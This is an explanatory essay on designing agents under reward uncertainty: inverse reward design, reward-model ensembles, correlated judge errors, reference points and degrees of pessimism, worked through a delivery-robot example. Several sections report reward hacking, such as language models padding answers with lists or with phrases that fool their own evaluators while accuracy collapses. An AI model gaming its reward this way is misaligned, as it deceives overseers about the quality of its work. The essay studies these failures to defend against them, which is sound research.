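Suppose the delivery robot's training map offers one route over 4 paved cells and another over 2 gravel cells, and the designer's function sends the robot over the paving. Under one hypothesis, the penalty is 1 for a paved cell and 3 for a gravel cell, so the routes have total penalties of 4 and 6. Under another, the penalty is 1 for either kind of cell, so the totals are 4 and 2. If β is 1 and the designer could have written only functions that lead to one route or the other, the chance of a function that leads over the paving is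 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before, the formula now gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%.

Neither route contains a red cell, so the penalty for red ground is multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w) and drops out. The written function is equally likely whether the true penalty is 1, 10 or 1,000, even if the designer explicitly wrote a penalty of 1. As long as the prior treats the types of ground separately, the belief about red ground does not change from the prior. H2 can therefore remain possible even when the written reward function contradicts it.

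Z(w) is hard to compute because it requires solving a planning problem for every function that the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, they used only a sample of those functions. In the other, they treated the behaviour resulting from the designer's function as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, then ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

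### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava cell, and compared a robot that took the written reward literally with one that inferred a belief from it and planned for the worst case in a sample from that belief. (They took the worst case separately at each step and measured rewards relative to behaviour in training, two choices that turned out to matter.)

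In some easy versions, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. A robot that took its reward literally might drive through lava, while the cautious robot went round because it had no evidence about the weight on lava. In another easy version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot could not infer which sensor the designer cared about, so it went to the target that both sensors recognised.

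The harder versions are more realistic because the robot had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. In one version the designer fitted a linear reward function to these raw observations, using 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The method worked about as well as in the easy versions. Lava produced unfamiliar numbers, and reward functions that penalised those numbers were as likely as the one the designer had fitted.

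In the other version, a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, and the designer assigned rewards to those labels. All methods did much worse. The literal robot did worse because a map contains several lava cells, and there is a fair chance that the classifier labels at least one of them a target. The cautious robot had to use linear functions of the raw numbers to explain behaviour that came from planning on classified terrain, and it also had to work out how uncertain to be about those functions.

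Many practical systems have a step like this classifier, and it can remove warning signs before they affect the belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward function close to the true one. Their example is a robot that sees terrain as three numbers for red, green and blue. If its reward function is linear, a colour midway between two others must get a score midway between theirs. If people's preferences about terrain don't follow this pattern, and there is no reason why they should, every hypothesis is far from those preferences and the inference can only choose the least inaccurate one.

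### A belief made of 2,000 networks

Neural networks can supply reward hypotheses without anyone listing features or penalties. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained an ensemble of 2,000 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they saw the examples. Each network is one hypothesis, so the belief contains whatever reward functions this kind of training tends to produce.

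Mohammedalamen and colleagues' simplest task uses pictures of handwritten digits. Ten actions each name a digit and earn 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise, while an eleventh, the help action, always earns 0.25. After training, the system sees pictures of clothes or letters, and a cautious system should ask for help. It can do so only if the networks disagree about the ten digit actions but agree about the help action. In the first version of their paper, the researchers explain why the networks agree about the help action. Training usually favours small weights. Since the help reward never varies, every network can fit it with weights near zero and a constant of 0.25, so its prediction is the same for any picture.

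The networks need enough data to learn that asking for help is safe. The researchers repeated the task with noise added to the rewards, so that a single example could not reveal that the help reward was constant. Trained on only 1% of the digits, about 600 pictures, the networks did not learn that help gave a small but safe reward. They treated asking for it as another gamble, so more robust policies were no more cautious. With 10% of the data, more robust policies were again more cautious, and the link was even stronger than with the full set. Robustness also reduced accuracy in the 1% test. In the first version of the paper, when the system planned for one picture at a time, the most robust policy named 87% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 96% for the policy that used the average over the belief.

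In the driving simulation, caution depended on how the networks generalised. The car earned a point for each space it moved forward, lost 2 points for each space off the road, and lost points equal to twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, it could hit obstacles only beside the road. According to Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the robust policies were careful with obstacles on the road because some of the networks generalised the penalty for off-road collisions to on-road ones. The training data contained no on-road collisions, so it gave the other networks no basis for doing the same.

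The input design probably helped. According to the first version, the researchers split each image into four layers, for pavement, ditch, car and obstacles. Because obstacles had their own layer, a network could easily learn that it is bad for the car to overlap with one, wherever that happens. If the input had not separated obstacles from the ground under them, fewer networks might have learned this. If none had, the agreement argument would apply, and even the most pessimistic policy would have driven into the obstacles at full speed.

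The letters show the opposite problem, where the networks agree and a person might prefer them not to. The most robust policy asked for help with most letters, but not with those that look like digits. It treated o as 0, s as 5, z as 2, and i, l and j as 1. (One sentence in the appendix to the published paper mistakenly says the policies were more likely to ask for help with these letters. The main text, the next part of the same appendix and the first version all say they were less likely to.) An ensemble measures unfamiliarity by how much its networks disagree, and they mostly agreed that a circle was a 0. Whether that is a fault depends on the job. A delivery robot could read "Flat O" as "Flat 0" and not ask for help, because its networks agreed.

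### Reward models that share a mistake

Developers of language models have a similar problem on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes on long enough, the language model may learn to give bad answers that score well, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores.

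Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores, which were the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are pessimistic rules. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and in some runs they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between real annotators. When the system wrote up to 12,500 answers and picked the one with the highest score, the pessimistic rules eliminated overoptimisation, but averaging did not in the runs with flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting away from the original model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times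 as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

Coste and colleagues state that taking the lowest score gives this protection as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. As in the agreement argument, if all five overrate it, the lowest score is also too high.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on preferences from real people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 models, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The models were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Averaging models from different pretraining runs helped. For summaries, the answers picked by an average of five such models beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3%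 when the five shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model.

The same researchers then looked for errors that every member of the ensemble shared, and found five. In the human comparisons for an assistant trained to be helpful, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text, and a system trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Averaging could not prevent any of this, because all five members rewarded it.

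A possible explanation from Eisenstein and colleagues is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases that resemble the training data, but often underestimate it far from that data. Training a language model moves its answers far from the data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The letters in the digit task were a mild example of this problem.

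### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

There is a good theoretical case for ensembles. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gains from training on an imperfect reward carry over to the true one if the two are close enough, and gives a rate at which averaging several imperfect rewards closes the gap. But averaging can close it completely only if the errors cancel.

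Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when they don't. Suppose J judges each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

σ² · (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) · ρ)

This variance shrinks towards zero as J grows if ρ = 0, but it never falls below σ²ρ if ρ is positive. J judges are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones.

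In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, a panel of any size with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

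Using models from different families reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer in none of 530 mathematics problems but in 6 of 198 hard science questions. The researchers excluded two of the six and traced each of the other four to a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared. In one case, all four models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram.

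Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose every judge scores an answer 2 points higher when it uses bullet points instead of prose. The bullet points might make the answer 2 points better, or every judge might overrate them by 2. The scores and the disagreement between judges are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence about quality.

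In one test, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging their scores led to a correct choice 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Using the lowest score, or weighting the judges by how their errors were related, was not reliably better than averaging. The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger models.

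Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried both an ensemble and outside evidence. They trained a language model on school mathematics without showing it the answers. Its reward was the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own solution was correct. Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%. With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three other models as evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. When the researchers returned to a single evaluator and included the true answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable. Including it in just 1% prevented most of the damage.

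### How much has to be right

These failures support the general objection that building safe systems around uncertainty requires too many parts to be nearly right at once. The delivery robot's features must distinguish red ground from pavement, its prior must include a high penalty for red ground, and its model of the courier must allow for the trolley. It must also learn from the right person, since a courier's habits may not reflect the homeowner's wishes. A mistake in any of these can leave the robot with a belief that misses what matters, and a robust policy will then guard against the wrong things.

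Some critics would prefer designs in which such mistakes do less damage. One proposal is a system that predicts how highly a person would rate each possible action after careful thought, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It has no long-term reward to pursue, so a prediction error is less likely to lead to a plan that works against people.

This may well be an improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing harms. The proposal is close to picking the best of many answers by predicted rating, and Coste and colleagues saw overoptimisation in that setting when they averaged five reward models trained on noisy labels. The more options a system has, the more likely it is to find one that the predictor overrates. Afrin and Shihab's bound on this effect grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so it is about 2.2 times as large for 32 options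 as for 2.

The objection is strongest when all the parts of the belief come from one source, because a single gap in the data or the features then affects every part. Defenders can reply that each part doesn't need to be right as long as the belief is wide enough to include the truth. Designers can widen it in several ways, but each has drawbacks.

### What a wider belief costs

The most obvious way to include the missing harms is to use a broader prior, with more features and more extreme penalties. This takes more computation, since inverse reward design has to solve planning problems to evaluate its hypotheses, but the amount is manageable for small problems. The bigger drawback is that a broader prior also brings in hypotheses like H3, under which ordinary pavement is dangerous. H3 is why the robot with three hypotheses left the pavement, so widening the belief can make the behaviour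 worse.

A more varied ensemble avoids hand-written hypotheses but needs more training. Eisenstein and colleagues got the best results by pretraining each member from scratch, which is impractical for most developers of large models. Even the 2,000 small networks in the digit task took about 50 hours on a graphics processor for each experiment. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that ensembles require too much computation for large language models that keep training on fresh feedback, and proposes a single reward model that also estimates its own reliability. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) similarly replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores. These methods need less computation, but when a single model is wrong and reports high confidence, there is no other model to reveal the error. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared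 methods for estimating this uncertainty and found that none was best in every case. It did not test what happens when a language model trains against the estimates.

Outside evidence is the most direct remedy for a shared error. Rentschler and Roberts needed very little of it, but they worked on school mathematics, which has known answers. On open-ended questions, somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. Afrin and Shihab held out two judges for this purpose and found that the judges ranked answers in weakly opposite orders (a correlation of −0.21, against +0.42 in mathematics). Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical guarantee against shared errors, but it was too loose to be useful with their 80 pairs of answers. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

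The last option is to add a hypothesis for harms that nobody has thought of. For the delivery robot this could be H4, under which each paved cell gives a reward of −1 and each cell of a ground type that the courier never crossed gives −30. Under H4 the long way has a return of −6 and the shortcut −32. If H1 to H4 are equally likely, the long way has both a better average (−9 against −14.25) and a better worst case (−18 against −32), so a robot that has to pick one of the two routes now stays on the pavement.

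Nothing in the recordings supports the number 30, though. With 15 instead, the shortcut's worst case would be −17 and a worst-case robot would cross the red ground. With 30, the robot accepts a detour of up to 10 paved cells, because under H3 the penalty for an eleventh would be too high. By setting this number, the designer chooses how much inconvenience people should put up with to avoid something unfamiliar, and the right amount is different for a lawn, a red carpet and a hole in the road. The set of reward functions in Liu and colleagues' method puts no limit on the penalty for unvisited ground, which amounts to choosing an infinite penalty.

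H4 also treats everything new as bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own cautious robot, which would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. They expected the best use of the belief to be asking the designer further questions.

H4 works only if the robot can tell that something is unfamiliar. If its camera software labels a patch of red clay as brick paving, the clay gets the same reward as paving under all four hypotheses, so the robot drives onto it.

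## What a bad outcome is measured against

The delivery robot takes the shortcut over red ground even with H2 in its belief, because H3's high penalty for paving gives the courier's everyday route the worst return of all. Designers who have no good reason to delete H3 can instead change what they compare the returns with.

### Why a worst case needs a zero point

The long way returns −6, −6 and −18 under H1, H2 and H3, and the shortcut returns −3, −12 and −10. Suppose H3 also includes a bonus of 12 points for delivering the parcel. Both routes deliver it, so the bonus does not change the difference between them under H3. Both averages rise by 4, so the shortcut still has the higher average. But the long way's worst case rises from −18 to −6, while the shortcut's stays at −12, so a robot that chooses the route with the best worst case switches from the shortcut to the long way.

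If a hypothesis adds the same constant to every policy's return, all the averages shift equally and their order stays the same. But the constant can change which hypothesis gives a policy its lowest return, and the worst case depends on that.

In the appendix to their paper on inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. They subtract the second action's features from both, which gives the second action a reward of zero under every hypothesis. A worst-case planner then chooses the second action unless the first is better under every hypothesis. The delivery robot likewise favours whichever route is set to zero. With the long way set to zero, the shortcut scores +3, −6 and +8, so the robot stays on the pavement. With the shortcut set to zero, the long way scores −3, +6 and −8, so the robot crosses the red ground.

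The robot's evidence does not determine where zero should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the features in the training environment leaves the inferred belief unchanged. Since the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary, the choice of a worst-case planner without a reference point depends partly on how the features happened to be encoded.

Reward models for language models have the same problem. When people compare two answers to a prompt, their choice shows only which is better, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if each model in an ensemble has its own constant, the lowest score is "meaningless". A model with a very low constant would always give the lowest score, and the other models would have no influence. They add a small penalty during training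 that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which places zero roughly midway between the two scores.

### Three reference points for a robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered three reference points. One is the initial state, whose reward they set to zero under every hypothesis. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the hypotheses disagree strongly about everything else. A parked delivery robot would score 0, so a worst-case robot that had to pick one option would set off only if delivery earned more than 12 points. If it did set off, it would take the shortcut, because subtracting zero from both routes leaves their scores unchanged.

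Another reference point is the average feature counts from training, meaning how much of each feature the robot collected when it followed the designer's reward function. With this reference point, a robot that is unsure what to do tries to match its behaviour in training.

The third option compares a route with the other routes. For each hypothesis, the planner takes the route's return and subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(return) over all routes, which roughly corrects for how much reward is available under that hypothesis. With only two routes, this is close to subtracting the better route's return. Under the three hypotheses, the long way scores about −3, 0 and −8, and the shortcut about 0, −6 and 0, so the shortcut has the better worst case.

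In a preliminary comparison in Lavaland, the grid world with unexpected lava, the training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route despite the lava. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

Choosing the worst hypothesis separately at each step, instead of once for the whole route, made an even bigger difference. The researchers suspect this is because they had only a sample of hypotheses from the belief. Choosing at each step requires, for each bad type of ground, at least one sampled hypothesis that penalises it, whereas choosing once requires a single hypothesis that penalises all the bad types.

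### BROIL's ambiguous demonstration

The clearest published example of a robust policy that goes against human intuition is an experiment by Brown and colleagues, who had raised the concern themselves. It uses their grid world of white and red cells. The single demonstration stays on white cells and never covers the top right corner, from which the shortest way out crosses red cells. The robot moves one cell at a time in four directions, and the discount factor is 0.95.

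Brown and colleagues used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to draw 2,000 reward functions that could explain the demonstration. They then computed BROIL policies with CVaR set to the worst 5% of these functions. One version scored policies by their return, and the other by baseline regret, which is their return relative to the demonstrator's.

With λ = 0, the most robust setting, the version based on return took a shortcut through a red cell, while the version based on baseline regret avoided red completely. As λ increased, the second version became more likely to take the shortcut. At λ = 1 the two versions were identical and both cut through red, since subtracting a constant does not change which policy has the highest average.

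The reason for the difference is which hypotheses end up in the worst 5%. For the version based on return, they included hypotheses with a heavy penalty for white cells, which had the same effect as H3 has on the delivery robot. Baseline regret, as Javed and colleagues show, can be written for hypothesis i as

Σ wᵢⱼ · (μⱼ − μⱼᴱ)

where the sum runs over the features j, wᵢⱼ is the reward for feature j, μⱼ is how often the policy encounters it, and μⱼᴱ is how often the demonstrator did. If the policy crosses as many white cells as the demonstrator, white drops out of the sum, whatever its penalty. Since the demonstrator never crossed red, every red cell counts in full.

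Two earlier methods did worse than either version. A risk-neutral method that tried to match the demonstrator's feature counts sometimes took shortcuts through red and sometimes moved away from the exit. A worst-case method that also used the demonstrator as its reference always avoided red, but it acted so randomly that it did not always reach the exit quickly. Brown and colleagues had adapted this method for features that might be good or bad, and their version penalised deviations from the demonstrator's feature counts in either direction. It therefore penalised visiting white less often than the demonstrator did, which few people would want.

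Brown and colleagues' experiment has no true reward function, and they did not ask anyone which policy looked safer. They evaluated the policies on the same 2,000 hypotheses, and the version based on baseline regret did better in the worst cases when they measured performance against the demonstrator, as it was designed to do. The experiment shows that the choice of reference point can determine whether a robot enters unfamiliar ground. It is reasonable to assume that a careful person would avoid the red cell, but the experiment did not test this.

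A return-based robot sometimes avoids unfamiliar ground. Javed and colleagues taught a simulated arm from five comparisons between demonstrations that never entered a certain region. With their method, the arm spent an average of 1.7 steps there per test episode, compared with 13.5 for a method that used the average reward. The reward hypotheses had only two features, one for the target and one for the uncertain region, so ordinary space had a reward of zero under every hypothesis. This choice of features in effect made familiar ground the reference point.

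### The courier or the best route

In the delivery robot example, the result depends on the reference point in the same way:

| Reference point | Long way (H1, H2, H3) | Shortcut (H1, H2, H3) | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6, −6, −18 | −3, −12, −10 | Shortcut |
| The courier | 0, 0, 0 | +3, −6, +8 | Long way |
| Best route under each hypothesis | −3, 0, −8 | 0, −6, 0 | Shortcut |

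The shortcut crosses four fewer paved cells and one more red cell. With the courier as the reference, the shortcut's score is therefore four times the penalty for paving minus the penalty for red ground. H3's high penalty for paving now only raises that score, and H2 becomes the worst hypothesis.

Adding a reference point also makes BROIL's λ affect the robot's choice again, whereas before the robot took the shortcut for every λ. The shortcut's average is +1.67, and its CVaR over the worst two thirds of the hypotheses is −1.5, while the long way scores 0 on both. The robot takes the long way if λ is below about 0.47 and the shortcut if it is higher.

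The last row of the table uses minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define a policy's regret under a hypothesis as how far it falls short of the best policy for that hypothesis, and they look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If its largest regret is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ, whichever hypothesis is true. They consider this less conservative than a plain worst case, because a hypothesis counts against a policy only if some other policy would do better under it.

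Minimax regret still sends the delivery robot over the red cell, because the shortcut's largest regret is 6 and the long way's is 8. The robot would lose 6 by crossing bad ground if H2 were true, and would miss a saving of 8 by not taking the shortcut if H3 were true. Minimax regret treats a missed saving and a harm as the same kind of loss, but someone who says the robot should have stayed on the pavement probably does not.

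Minimax regret has advantages elsewhere, especially when some situations are hopeless whatever the agent does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied agents that may learn a proxy goal, such as going to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually is. During training, an adversary chose levels with high regret, which tended to be those that distinguish the proxy goal from the true one, so the agents got more practice on them. In the maze, these agents learned the true goal even when only 1% of the available levels distinguished the two, whereas random sampling was not enough. A plain worst-case criterion might concentrate on levels that nobody can solve, but minimax regret avoids these because they have no regret. The true reward is known in these experiments, so they do not show that minimax regret is the right criterion when the reward is uncertain.

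### One hypothesis for both policies

Comparing a policy with the demonstrator's only works if both are evaluated under the same hypothesis. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) explain why in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, for a setting where the reward is known but the transition probabilities are uncertain. A common test accepts a new policy only if its worst possible return is higher than the best possible return of the policy already in use (the baseline).

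In one of their examples, both policies pass through a state where they may gain or lose 10 points, and the new policy earns an extra point elsewhere. The new policy is better by 1 whichever way the uncertain state turns out, but the test rejects it because its worst return, −9, is below the baseline's best, +10. The delivery robot would have the same problem. The test would reject the courier's route as a replacement for itself, because its worst return is −18 and its best is −6.

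Petrik and colleagues choose the policy that maximises the worst-case difference between its return and the baseline's, with both evaluated under the same hypothesis. Choosing the baseline itself would give a difference of zero, so the chosen policy is never worse than the baseline, as long as the true transition probabilities are among those considered. Finding this policy is NP-hard in their setting, where the transition probabilities are uncertain. It is much easier when only the rewards are uncertain, because the baseline's return is then a single number for each hypothesis, which BROIL's linear program can subtract.

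Liu and colleagues build a trusted reference policy into their method and prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the reference policy under the true reward. The bound holds only if the true reward is in their set of reward functions and the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. In five simulated environments, including traffic control and a pandemic, their policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. Policies trained with the earlier method still sometimes took actions that the reference policy never did, because the network meant to detect such actions had too little training. More training substantially reduced the problem.

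### When the demonstrator is a poor reference

A demonstrator's mistakes become part of the reference point. Suppose the courier crosses one cell of flower bed because the paved route around it has a step that the trolley cannot climb. We then can't tell from the recordings how bad it is to drive over flowers. Suppose also that the penalties are still 1, 1 and 3 for a paved cell, and 1, 20 and 4 for a flower bed cell.

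| | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's route (5 paved cells, 1 of flowers) | −6 | −25 | −19 |
| Way round (7 paved cells) | −7 | −7 | −21 |
| Way round compared with the courier | −1 | +18 | −2 |

Without a reference point (absolute return), the worst case is −25 for the courier's route and −21 for the way round, so a robot that maximises its worst-case score goes round the flowers. With the courier as the reference (baseline regret), the worst case is 0 for the courier's route and −2 for the way round. The robot then drives over the flowers to avoid scoring 2 points less than the courier, even though going round might score 18 points more. In this example, people would object to the behaviour that baseline regret produces.

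Baseline regret also gives less protection in places where the demonstrator never acted. BROIL estimates the demonstrator's return from the recordings, so the reference stays at six paved cells even on a map that has no such route. If the shortest paved route on a new map is 10 cells and the shortcut is unchanged, the paved route scores −4, −4 and −12, and the shortcut still scores +3, −6 and +8. The shortcut now has the better worst case, −6 against −12, because the reference offsets only six of the ten paved cells.

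A designer could try to predict what the courier would do on the new map, but the reference point would then depend on a model of the courier. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that keeping a system close to a learned imitation of a trusted person may constrain it very little in unprecedented situations, however safely that person behaves.

Comparing with the demonstrator can also block improvements. If H1 or H3 is true, the delivery robot that stays on the pavement gives up 3 or 8 points. Petrik and colleagues construct an example in which the best policy is better than the baseline, but their method keeps the baseline because the best policy might be worse under a transition model the method has not ruled out. The loss can be as large as the uncertainty in the model allows.

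Improvement is still possible where the hypotheses agree. If the courier had taken a detour through two unnecessary paved cells, the robot could skip it and score +2, +2 and +6. Javed and colleagues point out that a policy can copy the demonstrator where the belief is uncertain and do better where it is confident. In Liu and colleagues' traffic and pandemic simulations, the learned policies improved on the reference policy, which had the lowest average reward at every level of correlation tested.

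Recent methods explicitly fall back on a baseline policy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, which keeps the baseline's probability for any action that appears in the data fewer than a set number of times and improves the policy only elsewhere. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learned policy abstain and leave the decision to the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

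For language models, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to systems that write N answers and return the one with the highest score. The rule allows N above 1 only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement is positive. As the sample grows, the rule becomes less conservative and eventually selects the best candidate value of N. The confidence bound accounts for having too few samples, but not for a reward that measures the wrong thing.

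More data will not help the delivery robot in the same way, because it never leaves the pavement and so collects no data about red ground. Its uncertainty about the shortcut stays the same however many parcels it delivers.

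## How pessimistic the policy is

Once the delivery robot compares its routes with the courier's, its choice depends on how pessimistic the designer makes it. One setting determines what share of the unfavourable hypotheses the robot takes into account. Another determines whether it plans against a single unfavourable hypothesis for the whole trip or a new one at every step.

### How much of the worst counts

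CVaR averages a policy's return over the worst fraction q of the hypotheses. Each hypothesis in that fraction gets a weight of 1/q times its probability, up to 100%. A hypothesis on which the policy is harmful, with a probability of 1%, gets a weight of 20% if q is 5% and 100% if q is 1%.

Measured against the courier, the shortcut scores +3 under H1, −6 under H2 and +8 under H3, and the long way scores 0. If q is one third, CVaR counts only the −6. A larger q adds the +3 and then the +8. The shortcut's CVaR rises above zero only when q passes 0.79, so a robot that uses CVaR alone stays on the pavement unless its designer includes nearly four fifths of the hypotheses in the worst-case average.

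Changing λ in BROIL moves the same boundary. The robot switches to the shortcut at λ = 0.47 when q is two thirds, and at λ = 0.78 when q is one third. The k-of-N criterion has a similar effect. If the robot draws two hypotheses at random and counts only the worse one (1-of-2), the shortcut scores −1.44 on average, so even this mild setting keeps the robot on the pavement. Many combinations of settings produce the same route, so an observer couldn't work out the designer's choice by watching the robot.

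Javed and colleagues varied λ in three simulated tasks, including the one with the robot that could cut through grey ground with a 5% chance of losing 500 points. Their CVaR covered the worst 4% of the hypotheses, so for any route over the grey ground it included only the 500-point loss. At λ = 0.45, that hypothesis has a weight of 0.45 × 5% + 0.55 = 57%, more than eleven times its probability. The robot drove straight through the grey ground at high λ, avoided some of it at 0.45, and took a longer path almost entirely round it at low λ.

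In another task, a cart balanced a pole while moving along a track. One side of the track paid more points on average but might turn out to lose points, while the centre was safe under every hypothesis. As λ fell, the worst-case result improved and the average got worse. In the third task, a robot arm could pass through a region that had an 80% chance of a bonus and a 10% chance of an equal penalty. The arm entered it in fewer episodes as λ fell.

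The most cautious setting, λ = 0, did worse than λ = 0.2 on the map with the grey ground, both on average and in the worst cases, probably because training is unstable when it optimizes only for the worst cases. A designer who sets λ to zero to get the safest robot may therefore get a less safe one than with λ = 0.2.

The best λ also varied from task to task. Javed and colleagues reported a best value of 0.8 for a robot that collects rubbish and 0.3 for a boxing game. They found these values by measuring how well each policy did at the real task. That is a reasonable way to show what the method can do, but a designer who is unsure what people want has no such measurement to use when choosing λ.

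### One worst case for the trip, or one for every step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of reward functions from the belief and look for the route with the best worst case. Let w be one of these functions, written as a list of weights, and let w·φ(sₜ) be the reward it gives to the state at step t. The robot can take the minimum once for the whole route:

choose the route that maximises min over w of Σₜ w·φ(sₜ)

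Or it can take a separate minimum at each step:

choose the route that maximises Σₜ min over w of w·φ(sₜ)

In the second formula, the opponent may switch hypotheses partway through a route, so the route's score is never higher than in the first formula and is often lower.

Suppose the delivery robot can also phone the owner, which loses it 13 points for the delay and interruption. To keep the arithmetic simple, the robot again uses plain returns, without the courier as a reference, and must pick one option.

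| Option | H1 | H2 | H3 | Worst hypothesis for the whole trip | Worst penalty for each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | −6 | −6 | −18 | −18 | −18 |
| Shortcut | −3 | −12 | −10 | −12 | −16 |
| Phone the owner | −13 | −13 | −13 | −13 | −13 |

If one hypothesis applies to the whole trip, the robot takes the shortcut, because −12 is better than −13. If the robot instead assumes the worst penalty for each cell separately, the penalty is 3 for each paved cell, as in H3, and 10 for the red cell, as in H2. The routes then score −18 and −16, so the robot phones.

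No single hypothesis contains both of those penalties. H3 has a penalty of 3 for paving but only 4 for red ground, and H2 has a penalty of 10 for red ground but only 1 for paving. The robot phones to avoid a combination of penalties that it believes is impossible.

Whether this is a mistake depends on where the hypotheses came from. If H1, H2 and H3 are the only possibilities, the phone call is unnecessary given the robot's beliefs. But most beliefs are samples from a much larger set of hypotheses, and a sample can easily leave out a possible combination.

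Under a whole-trip minimum, a robot that has accepted one hazard can take on a second for little extra penalty if no hypothesis makes both severe. Suppose one hypothesis gives a penalty of 10 for each red cell and 1 for each gravel cell, and another reverses these. A route over one red cell has a worst case of −10. Adding a gravel cell lowers the worst case only to −11, since neither hypothesis penalises both kinds of ground heavily. A per-step minimum gives the same route −20.

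The chance of drawing a hypothesis in which every hazard is heavily penalised falls quickly as the number of hazards grows. Suppose there are two kinds of dangerous ground, and each is heavily penalised in a tenth of all hypotheses, independently of the other. In a sample of 20, there is a 77% chance that each kind is heavily penalised in at least one hypothesis, but only an 18% chance that both are in the same one.

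This agrees with the explanation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave for their result in Lavaland, where the per-step minimum was "substantially more robust". But they measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. Their comparison shows that the per-step minimum protects better against the effects of a small sample, but gives little information about how much useful behaviour is lost as a result.

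The per-step version is also easier to compute. It gives every cell one fixed penalty, so any ordinary planner can find the route. The whole-trip version needs something like BROIL's linear program, because the return no longer splits into a separate reward for each state.

The drawback of per-step pessimism is that it adds up. Suppose a route passes ten things, each harmful under a different one of ten hypotheses. The worst case for the whole trip contains one harm, but the per-step worst case contains all ten, even though exactly one of them will happen under the belief. A car in traffic passes hundreds of things that might conceivably matter, so per-step pessimism can quickly lead to a policy of never driving.

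### Ten thousand pictures or one

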